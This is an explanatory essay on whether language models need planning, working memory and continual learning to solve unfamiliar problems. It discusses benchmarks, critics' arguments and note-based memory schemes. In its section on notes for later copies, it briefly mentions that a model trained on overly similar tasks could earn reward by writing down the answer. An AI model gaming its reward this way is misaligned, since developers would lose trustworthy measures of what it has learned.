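# Planning, working memory and continual learning: what language models need to solve unfamiliar problems

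## What it means to generalise out of distribution, and the three capacities at issue

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. After training it can answer questions, write programs and prove theorems, and much of what it does well resembles something in its training material. How well it handles problems unlike that material is disputed. A common explanation for failure is that language models cannot plan ahead, lose track of a changing state over a long task, and stop learning when training ends. Whether reasoning that transfers to unfamiliar problems requires planning, working memory and continual learning, and whether present models lack them, depends a good deal on definitions, which vary from paper to paper.

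### Four ways to leave the training data

A model's training distribution is the range of problems it met in training and how often each kind appeared. Out-of-distribution generalisation is success on problems that differ in kind, length or rules from those in training. For decades, researchers usually tested language systems within the training distribution. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) describes how they split a dataset at random, trained on one part and tested on the other, so the test questions were new but of a familiar kind. Systems reached human-level scores on these tests but did worse when the topic changed or the sentences were longer.

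Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, give the idea a mathematical form. They measure the gap Δ between the training and test distributions as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any one set of problems. It runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If B is the worst possible loss on a single problem, then with probability at least 1 − δ

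R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

where R_test is the expected loss on test problems and R̂_train the average loss on n training examples. The bound is weaker than it may look. It is a ceiling, so a large gap permits failure without predicting it, and since no loss can exceed B anyway, the ceiling carries no information once Δ reaches one half. Sums of 21-digit numbers have no overlap with sums of shorter ones, which makes Δ equal to 1, yet a child who can do the short sums can do the long ones. The size of the gap matters less than its kind.

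Longer problems are the easiest kind of unfamiliar problem to set up. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains models to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits (1011 + 0110 = 10001, for instance) and then tests them on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. The rule for carrying stays the same, but ordinary transformers, the network design behind most language models, struggle with the longer sums unless the researchers add hints that index the digits.

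A problem can also combine known parts in a new way. Zhao and colleagues trained small models, with at most 3 billion weights, to apply two operations to strings of letters. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. The models saw three of the four possible pairs of operations (rotate twice, rotate then shift, and shift then rotate). On the missing pair, shift twice (APPLE to PLEAP), they got both the working and the answer right in 0.01% of cases, compared with 100% on the pairs they had seen. However, a share of about 0.015% of examples of the missing kind was enough for them to generalise quickly. The result shows how a new combination can make a model fail, but it is poor evidence about the large models of late 2026.

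A problem is further from the training data when it involves a new rule. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) sets familiar tasks, such as reversing a list, in esoteric programming languages, which people mostly invent as curiosities and whose instructions work on unusual principles. It compares the scores with those in a mainstream language. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes a related case in which the rules stay the same but the method has to change. In training, the model counts five-letter words made from a small set of letters, which it can do by listing cases. The test asks for the number of words of length n made from three letters, with no letter appearing more than n − 1 times. Listing cases doesn't work for general n. The quick method is to count all 3ⁿ strings and subtract the three that repeat a single letter.

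Finally, a problem can lack a stated goal, as in the interactive grid games of *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), where nobody tells the player the rules or what counts as winning.

It is easy to tell which inputs are out of distribution when the experimenter chooses the training data. When a model is trained on a large part of the internet, nobody can say with confidence what its training data lacked. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids this problem by training a small model on machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, and then adding typos.

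### How a transformer produces text

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each token's numbers using the tokens before it, giving more weight to the relevant ones, and a further step transforms each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the stack again. Every token gets the same number of layers however hard the question, which limits how long a chain of calculation the network can complete before it outputs a token.

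The weights are the numbers that the network learns in training, and they determine what each layer does. Developers normally freeze them before release, so a conversation doesn't change them. The model must then get its knowledge of the task at hand from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. *LiveMem* (2026) writes the next output as a draw from p_θ(y | C), where θ stands for the fixed weights and C for the contents of the window. If two conversations have identical windows, the probabilities for the next token are the same, whatever happened earlier.

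*You don't need long context* (2026) reports that many leading models have context windows of around 256,000 tokens or more. An elaborate literary work fits into 16,000 to 50,000 tokens. A model loses anything that drops out of its window unless the harness, the software that controls the model's input and tools, puts it back.

Because the model reads its own output, it can write down intermediate steps and then use them, which is called chain of thought. A partial result that the network could not have carried through the rest of a calculation becomes text that every later token can attend to.

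### Planning, working memory and continual learning

Planning means choosing a present step by representing later steps or goals. Computer science has an older definition that concerns only behaviour, and *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) adopts it. Under this definition, a planning task consists of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, a starting state and some goal states. A plan is valid if each action is possible in the state where it is taken and the last one leads to a goal state. A program can check a plan's validity without looking inside the model, but the check doesn't show whether the model worked the plan out or reproduced it from its training data.

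Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, look for the planning process itself. In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", a model needs some representation of "accountant" before the word appears if it is to write "an" for the right reason. Under their definition, this counts as planning only if the representation causes the later word and also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. Decoding a future word from the network's activations is not enough, because output can be predictable without being planned, as when a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6.

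Working memory is the information a system keeps available and updates while it works on one task. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) treats the context window as its main carrier in language models, but the psychological term covers more than storage. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) points out that human working memory selects and transforms what it holds, whereas an ordinary context window is a passive buffer. According to *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025), the load on working memory does not depend on the amount of text, so a short puzzle with many interacting constraints can demand more than a long document.

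An experiment in *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference. In one example, Leo starts with 15 points, gets 2 from Carol, loses 2 and then loses 3, and the model must say how many he has now (12). Across 18 models, with any built-in reasoning mode switched off, accuracy was 84.9% on single-step arithmetic but 31.7% on items with three to seven updates, when the reply had to be one number. The whole list of updates stayed in the context window, so storage was not the problem. When the prompt asked the same models to write out their steps and gave them room to do so, accuracy on the same items rose to 88.0%. The strict format caused some of the low scores. On the longer sequences, for instance, every reply from Claude Sonnet 4.5 hit the 16-token limit. But at 100 updates most replies were well-formed and wrong, so the format does not explain all of the errors.

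Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience gained after the original training. A longer chain of thought or a wider search may improve one answer, but as Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Learning in Transition*, it usually leaves the system unchanged for the next question. In the classical version of the problem, a network learns a series of tasks, updating its weights on each with little or no access to the earlier data. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which the update for a new task damages performance on old ones. *Continual Learning in Transition* widens the term to include memories, skill libraries and working rules that a system keeps outside its weights.

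In-context learning is close to the border between working memory and continual learning. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) describes it as a model adapting to a task from a few examples in the prompt, without changing its weights. The adaptation can be fast and quite general, but it is lost once the examples leave the context window, unless some part of the system has saved them.

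Each capacity can thus have its seat in more than one place.

| | In the weights | In the context window | In files and software outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Learned circuits represent a later word or goal and steer the present token | The model writes a plan and then follows it | A search program tries out moves and keeps the best |
| Working memory | Learned circuits update a running value from layer to layer | The model writes down each new value | The harness stores the current state and shows it again at every turn |
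| Continual learning | Further training changes the weights | Corrections improve later answers while they remain in view | Notes, skill files and new tools return in later sessions |

The weights column needs a qualification for working memory, because the weights hold only the procedure for updating a running score. The score itself exists in the network's activations, the temporary numbers it computes for each token. A single system can also combine the columns. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* a system that adapts quickly through its context, stores what it learns in a long-term memory outside the core model, and occasionally trains that material into the weights.

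### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

Much of the dispute draws on a definition of intelligence by the AI researcher François Chollet and the puzzles he based on it. In 2019 he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can get a system to almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring efficiency instead, meaning how much new ability a system gains across a range of tasks, relative to what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. By this standard, a chess program that needs millions of games to become good is less intelligent than a person who plays decently after fifty, even if the program wins every match between them.

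Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus is now called ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the format that ARC-AGI-1 shares with its successor. Each task shows two to five pairs of coloured grids. Each pair has an input and the output that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. The tasks require no language and no knowledge of the world beyond basics such as counting, the persistence of objects, and simple geometry.

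In one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the input is roughly a set of coloured rectangles with holes and some larger shapes with holes, and in the output the larger shapes have changed colour. The rectangles act as a key: if the red rectangle has two holes, every larger shape with two holes turns red. The solver has to see that the rectangles stand for something, count the holes in each shape, look up the number in the key and recolour the shape. The difficulty lies in working out these simple steps from a handful of examples.

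ARC-AGI-2 was created because ARC-AGI-1 had become too vulnerable to brute-force search. Chollet and colleagues report that entries to a 2020 competition, most of them variations on brute-force search through possible programs, had between them solved 49% of the private test tasks. Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two reasoning steps, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). ARC-AGI-2 tasks may combine several rules, make each step depend on the result of the last, or require the solver to use a cue, such as the colour of an outline, to work out which side to stack shapes on. In tests with 407 participants, people solved 62% of the test grids they attempted, and each task in the final evaluation sets was solved by at least two people. Chollet and colleagues give an average of 2.7 minutes per completed task, but in a later paper the ARC Prize Foundation gives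 about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1.

These puzzles test two of the four shifts, new rules and new combinations. They also require some working memory, since the solver must keep the key available while it works on the shapes. They barely test continual learning, because each task is designed to be unique and a solver can start every one from scratch.

### What it takes to show that a capacity matters

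People arguing about planning, memory and learning tend to shift between three claims of different strength: that a capacity helps with unfamiliar problems, that no system can reason about such problems without it, and that only a new architecture can provide it.

Evidence that a capacity helps is fairly easy to get. An experimenter keeps the model and the problems the same, supplies the capacity and checks whether the score rises. The points-tracking test does this with written steps. It also shows what happens when the steps are taken away, which bears more directly on whether they are necessary. Without them, most of the models fail on most of the items. GPT-5.2 still answered 56 of the 60 short items correctly without writing anything down, so at that length written steps were necessary for some models but not for GPT-5.2.

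A single system that solves a problem without a given capacity shows that the capacity isn't necessary for solving it. Earlier researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model completed it with a line ending in "rabbit". When they suppressed the model's internal features for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead, which is good evidence that the model had planned its rhyme. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the couplet to a much smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. It also rhymed, but they found no sign of a plan, so planning is evidently not the only way to produce a rhyme. They also excluded cases in which suppression turned the output into nonsense, which was sensible, since damage to the whole network would look much like the loss of one capacity.

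The claim about architecture needs the most evidence. Testing it requires networks that differ only in design and have the same training data, computing power and harness. Suppose a network that loops through its layers several times adds 60-digit numbers correctly, and an ordinary transformer with the same training does not. That would show that looping helps with long sums. To show that looping is necessary, one would also have to show that the ordinary transformer still fails when given index hints on the digits, carries written out in a chain of thought, or a harness with a calculator, none of which changes its architecture. Even a proof that a fixed stack of layers cannot finish some computation in a single pass would not show that a different architecture is necessary, because a model that writes out its steps makes many passes.

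## The view that language models need a different architecture

Several prominent critics think language models will not reach human-level intelligence as they are now built and trained. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that they cannot plan properly because they have no adequate model of how the world works. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards for what it does), argues that they do not learn from the consequences of their actions. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, thinks their main weakness is that they cannot get better at a job by doing it. LeCun mainly objects to the design of the network and what it learns to predict. Sutton and Patel object that the models stop learning too early, and it is less obvious that fixing this requires replacing the transformer.

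### World models and planning by search

LeCun's alternative starts from a world model, which predicts what state the world will be in after an action. In a talk that Brown University (2026) reported in April, he said that a system with such a model can use it to plan. If s_t is the present state and a_t an action, the model computes

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)

and the planner applies f repeatedly to work out where a sequence of actions would lead. It searches for the sequence whose predicted outcome best fits the goal, carries out the first action, observes what happens and searches again.

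In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed that a network first encode what it observes as a more abstract list of numbers, and then predict the next list instead of the next raw observation. The encoder can leave out details such as the thousands of moving leaves that a car's camera records, which nobody can predict and which don't matter for driving.

Keeping the world model separate from the goal would let a system use what it has learned on new tasks. A system with a model of how objects move can plan to stack a shelf even if it has only cleared one, because it can run the same search with a new goal. A system that has instead learned what people usually do needs examples of people in a similar situation.

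LeCun thinks language models lack more than planning. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he also asked for consistent memory, reasoning, and safety by design instead of by fine-tuning. Persistent memory is among the aims of his company, AMI Labs, according to Smith (2025).

LeCun still held this view in 2026. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that there is a market for language models but that they will not lead to human-level intelligence. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that at the RAISE Summit he acknowledged that they can write code and pass the bar exam, but called them "completely useless, essentially" on real signals such as video or industrial sensor readings.

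That last claim is the easiest to test, because a language model that handled a robot or a stream of sensor readings even moderately well in an unfamiliar setting would refute it. The forecast about human-level intelligence is harder to test, since researchers have no agreed way to measure it. Success in mathematics doesn't settle whether LeCun is right, because his argument is about worlds whose rules the system has to discover, and in mathematics it already knows what each permitted step will do.

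### Whether errors compound

LeCun has often used a short calculation to argue that language models become less reliable the longer their output. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, make the same argument. Each token depends on what the model has already written, including its mistakes. Suppose that each step goes wrong with probability e, that the steps are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error. The probability that n steps all succeed is then

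P(n) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate per step of e = 0.01, this gives a success rate of about 37% for 100 steps and about 0.004% for 1,000. Halving the error rate only doubles the length of task a model can complete with a given success rate.

The arithmetic is right, but one of its assumptions, that errors are spread evenly over problems, is unlikely to hold. Suppose a model makes no mistakes on nine problems in ten, and on the tenth goes wrong with probability 0.1 at each step. Its average error rate is still 0.01, but it now completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. For the same average error rate, this kind of variation between problems always gives a higher success rate than the formula does.

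Recovery matters more for long tasks. Let r be the probability, at each step, that a model that has gone wrong notices and gets back on track. The probability that it is on track after n steps becomes

P(n) = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)](1 − e − r)^n

If r = 0, this reduces to the original formula. If e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the probability levels off at about 91% as the task gets longer.

r is probably above zero. Patel (2025) describes reasoning models that notice when an approach isn't working and correct themselves. He also describes Claude Code, a programming agent, producing a working application from a vague specification in about ten minutes. If 1% of tokens contained a fatal error, an application of 5,000 tokens would almost never work, and even at 0.1% it would work less than 1% of the time. Patel's example is an anecdote and doesn't measure r, but it is hard to reconcile with the simple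 version of the argument.

The argument still has some merit when a model can't detect or undo its errors. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, noticing the mistake doesn't restore it. A context full of earlier mistakes may also mislead the model, so that it makes more errors (e rises) and corrects fewer of them (r falls) as the task goes on.

Small errors also accumulate in world models, however, because a planner that applies a learned model a hundred times feeds each prediction into the next. The planner limits this by observing the world again and making a new plan. A language model does much the same when it runs its own program and reads the error messages, so the calculation of how errors accumulate seems to support only the use of feedback, regardless of architecture.

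### A comparison in an invented game

Alaswad and colleagues also argue more broadly that a language model learns to predict text, which is only a partial record of the states and events that produced it. Different situations can produce the same sentence, and prose rarely records exact speeds or everything that happens at once. They accept that language models represent some facts about the world internally. But the training objective doesn't require the model to keep those representations consistent as the situation changes, so they expect it to produce text that only sounds plausible when a problem is unfamiliar.

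They illustrate this with a game they invented, FLUX, which starts with the numbers 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 in a row. Two players, the Shrinker and the Amplifier, take turns to double a number or halve it, rounding down, and a number that reaches zero leaves the row. The Shrinker wins if only one number is left, and the Amplifier wins if the sum exceeds 20. If neither has won by move 15, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain, and otherwise the Amplifier wins.

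A language model translated the written rules into a simulator, and a reinforcement-learning agent trained in it for 30,000 games. The agent then played 600 games against GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It won 79% of them, and the language models won 11%. Alaswad and colleagues attribute the remaining 10% to invalid moves. The language models let the sum run up to the limit when this suited their opponent, and chose positions that no longer existed. They could see the current row at every turn, so they did not need to remember it. As in the points-tracking test, they had trouble working with information that was already in the context window.

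This may be only weak evidence about world models. The agent had thousands of practice games, while the language models had none. Its simulator was exact, so the experiment didn't test a learned world model. The baselines also weaken the argument. Random moves beat the trained Shrinker in about 10% of games, and the language models won 10% to 16% in the same role, little better than random. A simple hand-written rule that looked one move ahead, without the simulator, beat the trained Shrinker in all 1,000 games.

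Alaswad and colleagues call the result an illustration rather than a proof. They predict that systems without an explicit, updated state will do worse on tasks that need long-term tracking and planning. If a current language model played such games without a simulator and did no worse as they grew longer, that would be evidence against the prediction. A model that needed a simulator could perhaps write one, since a language model wrote the one in this experiment.

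### Learning from consequences

Sutton thinks the problem starts with what language models learn from. In *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that they learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen if it acts. He also thinks that they have no substantial goal, and that without one nothing they say is right or wrong, so they have nothing to learn from while in use.

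Temporal-difference learning, one of Sutton's best-known contributions, shows what he has in mind. The system keeps an estimate V(s) of how well things will turn out from state s. When it moves to state s′ and receives a reward R, it makes the adjustment

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where α sets the size of the adjustment and γ determines how much later rewards count. The bracket measures how far the outcome differed from what the system expected. If a chess player captures a piece and its estimate of winning rises, the rise reinforces the move long before the game is over. A deployed language model with frozen weights makes no such adjustment.

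Patel objected that models do change course within a chain of thought when an approach fails. Sutton replied that they still make no real prediction of what will happen next. I think Patel has the stronger argument about a single session, since a model that drops a failed approach has responded to a consequence. Sutton's point is stronger for later sessions, because the model starts each one with the same weights.

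He links transfer and learning through what he calls the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any system that acts in it, so nobody can supply all the relevant knowledge in advance. For example, a worker becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, who aren't in any training set. On this view, a system has to keep learning in an unfamiliar situation to do well there.

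Sutton also makes a more radical claim about gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts weights in whatever direction reduces the error. If several solutions fit the training problems, he says, nothing in the method favours the one that works on new problems. He thinks networks that generalise well do so because researchers tinkered until they did. The small models that learned three pairs of letter operations and failed on the fourth fit this description. But the claim is about gradient descent in general, and an experimenter could test it by training networks on data that two rules fit equally well. If the networks regularly picked the rule that also works on new problems, without such tinkering, Sutton would be wrong. He gives little weight to the successes of large models, since nobody knows exactly what was in their training data.

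Sutton wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) with David Silver, a lead researcher on the Go program AlphaGo. According to Amii's summary in *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), the paper forecasts that AI will move from learning solely from human data to learning through its own interactions. In 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such systems, and they explained their plans in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

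Sutton also says there that AI lacks the ability to learn a model of the world and then plan with it, which is close to what LeCun says is missing. He says the field has no instances of this, though he allows that there is probably a counterexample. There are several, including two that Alaswad and colleagues mention: MuZero, which learned the dynamics of Go and Atari games, and Dreamer, which plans in imagined sequences of events. Javed's claim is easier to defend. He says no system learns a model and plans with it using abstractions it has discovered for itself.

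Sutton also thinks that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". His first remedy is to give every weight its own learning rate and have the system learn those rates, so that a new example alters a few weights and leaves most of them nearly unchanged. The second is continual backprop, which keeps adding new units with random weights during training. Ordinary training then determines which of them are useful. Without new units, he says, a network loses the variety it started with.

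Javed doubts that these methods would work on an existing model, because the network has to learn how to learn from the start, but he thinks they would work for a new foundation model. He also considers Cursor's Tab, a code-completion model that its developers keep updating with data from many users, to be continual learning, though inefficient. So Sutton and Javed mainly want a different learning algorithm, and they give no reason why a transformer couldn't use it. A system with frozen weights that kept improving for months in a changing environment, and carried its skills into new tasks, would be strong evidence against their view.

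### Getting better at a job

Patel came to his argument by trying to use language models for his podcast. In his June 2025 essay, he rates them 5 out of 10 on tasks such as tidying up transcripts and choosing clips. A human editor might start no better, he argues, but would improve over the following months. He compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions, which he thinks would never be good enough.

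He does see learning within a session. When he writes an essay with a model and rewrites its first few paragraphs, its later suggestions improve, but the improvement disappears when the session ends. Compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary, preserves only part of the improvement. Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimisation that had taken considerable effort to develop together, because the summary had left out the reason for the optimisation.

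This is connected to transfer because many jobs depend on information that appears only during the work. Developers can let a thousand copies of a model attempt the same programming problem, but they can't rerun an election or a court case. In June 2026, Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that a system in such a field has to learn from a small amount of messy, unrepeatable experience.

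Current models need a great deal of data. According to Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a person has heard or read about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. One objection to this comparison is that evolution has already done much of the human's training. Patel replies that the genome, at about 3 gigabytes, is too small to store the equivalent of a large model's weights.

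Nor does he think that larger models will close the gap. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, gives a model's loss (its error in predicting text) as

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. An infinitely large model would eliminate the middle term. For a model that divides its computing budget optimally between size and data, that term is about 0.8 times the last one, so the infinite model could reach the same loss with roughly a ninth of the data. Patel rounds this to a tenth. Either way it is tiny compared with a gap of many thousandfold. This is a good argument that scaling up the same recipe won't produce human data efficiency, but it leaves open whether the remedy is a new network, a new training method or better use of the context window.

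The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to the 2025 essay that the difference between models and people is one of degree. People seem to learn at work by noticing what went well and adjusting, and reinforcement learning could let a model do the same. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. AI companies also disagree about how hard continual learning is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, sided with Patel, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it might prove easier than it looks.

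That December, Patel (2025) argued that AI companies were paying for training environments to teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets, which would make little sense if models were about to learn such skills by themselves. The spending might still make sense as a stopgap, or as a way to teach the general skills that learning on the job requires.

By June 2026 Patel was more open to the opposing view. If new employees need six months to become productive, perhaps a model could hold six months of work in its context window. He calls it an open empirical question whether training on enough tasks with checkable answers will produce a model that learns this well in context. His main evidence against it is Amodei's remark that models can perform worse on contexts longer than those they were trained on, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

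Patel still wants the learning to go back into the weights, because a growing record for every user would be unmanageable and because compression helps people to generalise. These are reasons to prefer weight updates, though the first is more about practicality than reasoning ability. He also made testable forecasts, giving even odds that AI would be able to handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that by 2032 it would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. If a model with frozen weights could learn jobs that easily, Patel would be wrong about where the learning has to happen.

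### Separate memories

Dorovatas and colleagues propose a system that combines learning in context with occasional training of the weights. It adds two memories to a core model. Working memory holds the current input and unfinished reasoning, and long-term memory holds facts, events and past solutions. During a task, the system brings relevant items from long-term memory into working memory and selects what to store. It trains the weights in quieter periods, when it reviews its stored experience. The design resembles a theory of the brain in which the hippocampus records episodes quickly and the cortex gradually learns their general patterns.

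Dorovatas and colleagues separate the memories because each way of storing information has a weakness. Text is easy to add and delete, but the store keeps growing, and a record of one case may not help much with a case that looks different. Weights are compact and support generalisation, but new material interferes with old and is hard to remove. Moving lessons from particular cases into the weights would improve transfer, and because this would happen rarely, the risk of forgetting would be smaller.

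Their paper proposes the combination but includes no experiment to show that it works better. They name two alternatives that would make it unnecessary. If a frozen model with a long context and a good search tool could keep up with years of changing work at a reasonable cost, nobody would need to retrain the core. If a single network could keep learning from new experience without forgetting, there would be less need for a separate store. Sutton thinks such a network is achievable, so the critics of present language models disagree about what should replace them.

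*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. The learner should run continuously, with no resets and no outside signal that a new task has begun, and should update itself throughout. A frozen model whose context is cleared after each session would not qualify. A model that saved everything it saw would also fail, because the standard includes fixed limits on storage and computation. Transfer is one of the paper's ten desirable properties, meaning that the system should acquire knowledge before any reward makes it useful and apply it when a new goal calls for it.

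Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation in which one agent shows all ten properties, which also include persistent memory, a world model that the agent keeps revising, and planning at several levels. But they don't regard the ten as necessary conditions, and they avoid prescribing an architecture. Their requirement to keep updating applies to the complete system, so it seems to allow a frozen network with an external memory that it revises as it works. If such a system retained its skills and kept acquiring new ones within the storage limits, it would meet much of their standard without changing its weights.

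## The view that trained transformers and the software around them are enough

The opposing view is that language models can plan, remember and learn without a new kind of network. Some supporters expect training to produce these abilities. Others accept doing part of the work outside the network, in summaries, files, search programs and code, as long as the whole system solves the problem. The two positions are compatible, but different evidence would count against each.

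### Learning how to learn

Anthropic's Dario Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that training and learning inside the context window "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, though he wasn't sure and allowed that there may be gaps. Pre-training on text and the reinforcement learning that follows give a model much broader knowledge than any person has. He places this process somewhere between evolution and what a person learns in a lifetime. He compares learning inside the context window to learning on the job, only "a little weaker and a little short term". A million tokens of context would take a person days or weeks to read.

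It may seem odd that a network with frozen weights can learn anything, but a simple example shows how ordinary training could teach it to. Suppose each training document records the flips of a different coin, and nobody states the coin's bias. The weights can't contain the bias of a coin that the network has never met, so to predict well it has to estimate the bias from the flips so far. If every bias is equally common in training, the best possible prediction after h heads in n flips is

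P(next flip is heads) = (h + 1)/(n + 2)

which gives 75% after eight heads in ten. A network that learned to predict in this way would adapt to each new coin without any change to its weights. In-context learning, on this account, is a way of learning that the network acquired in training.

The example also shows a possible limit of such learning. If a coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, this network would keep predicting about 50% however many flips it was given, because its training never rewarded it for using their order. Defenders of the current approach expect sufficiently varied training to leave few such gaps.

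Reinforcement learning could do something similar for planning and memory. The developer rewards the model for finishing a long task, and the reward strengthens whatever the model did along the way, including any plan it wrote and any note it later used. Patel describes the leading laboratories' bet in similar terms. They train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, and hope that the models will develop general skills, such as making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. If that happens, how quickly a model learns within a session matters much more than how much data it needed in training, because developers pay for training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

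Patel's doubts start from models' slow progress, by June 2026, at operating a computer. Computer use should suit reinforcement learning, because it is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item from a shop. But Amazon would block developers who sent a thousand copies of a model through the same checkout. Developers can build imitation websites for practice instead, and Patel expects rapid progress once models can build them faithfully. Models can't practise elections or court cases this way, so the bet depends on skills from repeatable tasks carrying over to unrepeatable ones, which is itself out-of-distribution generalisation.

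Asawa, who co-created the test Continual Learning Bench, faults developers for having given models "a huge amount of capabilities" instead of teaching them how to learn, according to the training-data company Snorkel AI. A coding agent, for example, explores a codebase in one session and then explores it again in the next. However, Snorkel AI also reports that in-context learning still outperforms more elaborate memory systems, which fits Amodei's view quite well.

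Amodei's evidence comes mostly from programming. He said users of Claude Code rarely complain that it lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel replied that programming is unusual because the codebase serves as an external memory. Amodei answered that if a model only has to read the codebase, then what a new employee spends six months learning was available from text all along.

This is a good reply for written knowledge, but it is less convincing for video editing, which depends on the tastes of an audience and an employer. Amodei suggested that a model could study the history of earlier edits, read what viewers say online and ask the staff questions. He guessed, at roughly even odds, that within one to three years a system would match an editor who had spent six months in the job. The disagreement is about how much unwritten knowledge a system can turn into text this way, and neither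 man offered a measurement.

It is also unclear whether six months would fit in a context window. Patel suggested that it might take 10 million to 100 million tokens, and said that windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 but not much since. Epoch AI, a research group, reports by contrast that context lengths are growing 30-fold a year and that models are getting much better at using them. At that rate, windows would grow from one million to 100 million tokens in about 16 months, while at threefold a year it would take more than four years. Amodei regards longer contexts as an engineering problem, mainly one of storing the network's intermediate results for every earlier token. Epoch AI warns that without progress in hardware and algorithms, such contexts could be prohibitively slow or expensive.

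### Notes for later copies

A system that can save what it learns does not need as large a context window. "Prosaic continual learning" proposes getting the effect of learning on the job with methods that developers already have. When a model finishes a task, it writes short notes, such as "this company prefers German", which every later session loads automatically. It also writes longer documentation, which stays on disk until a later copy of the model looks it up.

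Present agents already do this, though often not very well. Writing a useful note is harder than it sounds. The model has to work out which of the things it now knows came from the task and which a fresh copy would know anyway, and then guess how that copy will read the note. Developers could train this skill directly. Instead of scoring the model as soon as it finishes, they would give its notes to new copies, set those copies further tasks, and reward

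J = Σ S_k(m) − λ|m|

where m stands for the notes, S_k(m) for the score on the k-th later task with the notes available, |m| for their length and λ for the penalty on length. Most of the later tasks should resemble the original, so that the notes are of some use. A few should be quite different, so that the model learns to ignore notes that don't apply. If too many were identical to the original, the model could earn its reward by writing down the answer, and the training would teach it nothing about transfer.

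If a model has a window of one million tokens and half is reserved for the current task, the other half can hold notes from earlier tasks. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of notes per task, that half would fill in roughly 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which inherits the notes and compresses them. New models improve general ability, while the notes supply what is particular to the job. Supporters argue that replacing the model every day or every hour would be equivalent to continual learning in the weights. That seems right only if the developer also trains each new model on the lessons in the notes. Otherwise, everything the system has learned at work stays in the notes, however often the model changes. The training scheme is also only a sketch, and no experiment has tested it.

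Companies already describe written memory as learning. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* announces that agents can "learn from every session", and these memories are files that developers can export. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a further step, "dreaming", which helps the model organise its memory and correct mistakes. The Chinese outlet 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) reports that Anthropic defines agent memory as only what the model takes from experience and keeps between sessions, which excludes changes to the weights, in-context learning and compaction. On one test of database questions, such memory raised Claude Opus 5.5's average score from 0.655 to 0.838, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*.

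These definitions affect whether a prediction counts as correct. The publication Transformer reported in January 2026 that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected continual learning to be solved "in a satisfying way" that year. Whether he was right depends partly on whether giving a model a folder of notes counts as continual learning.

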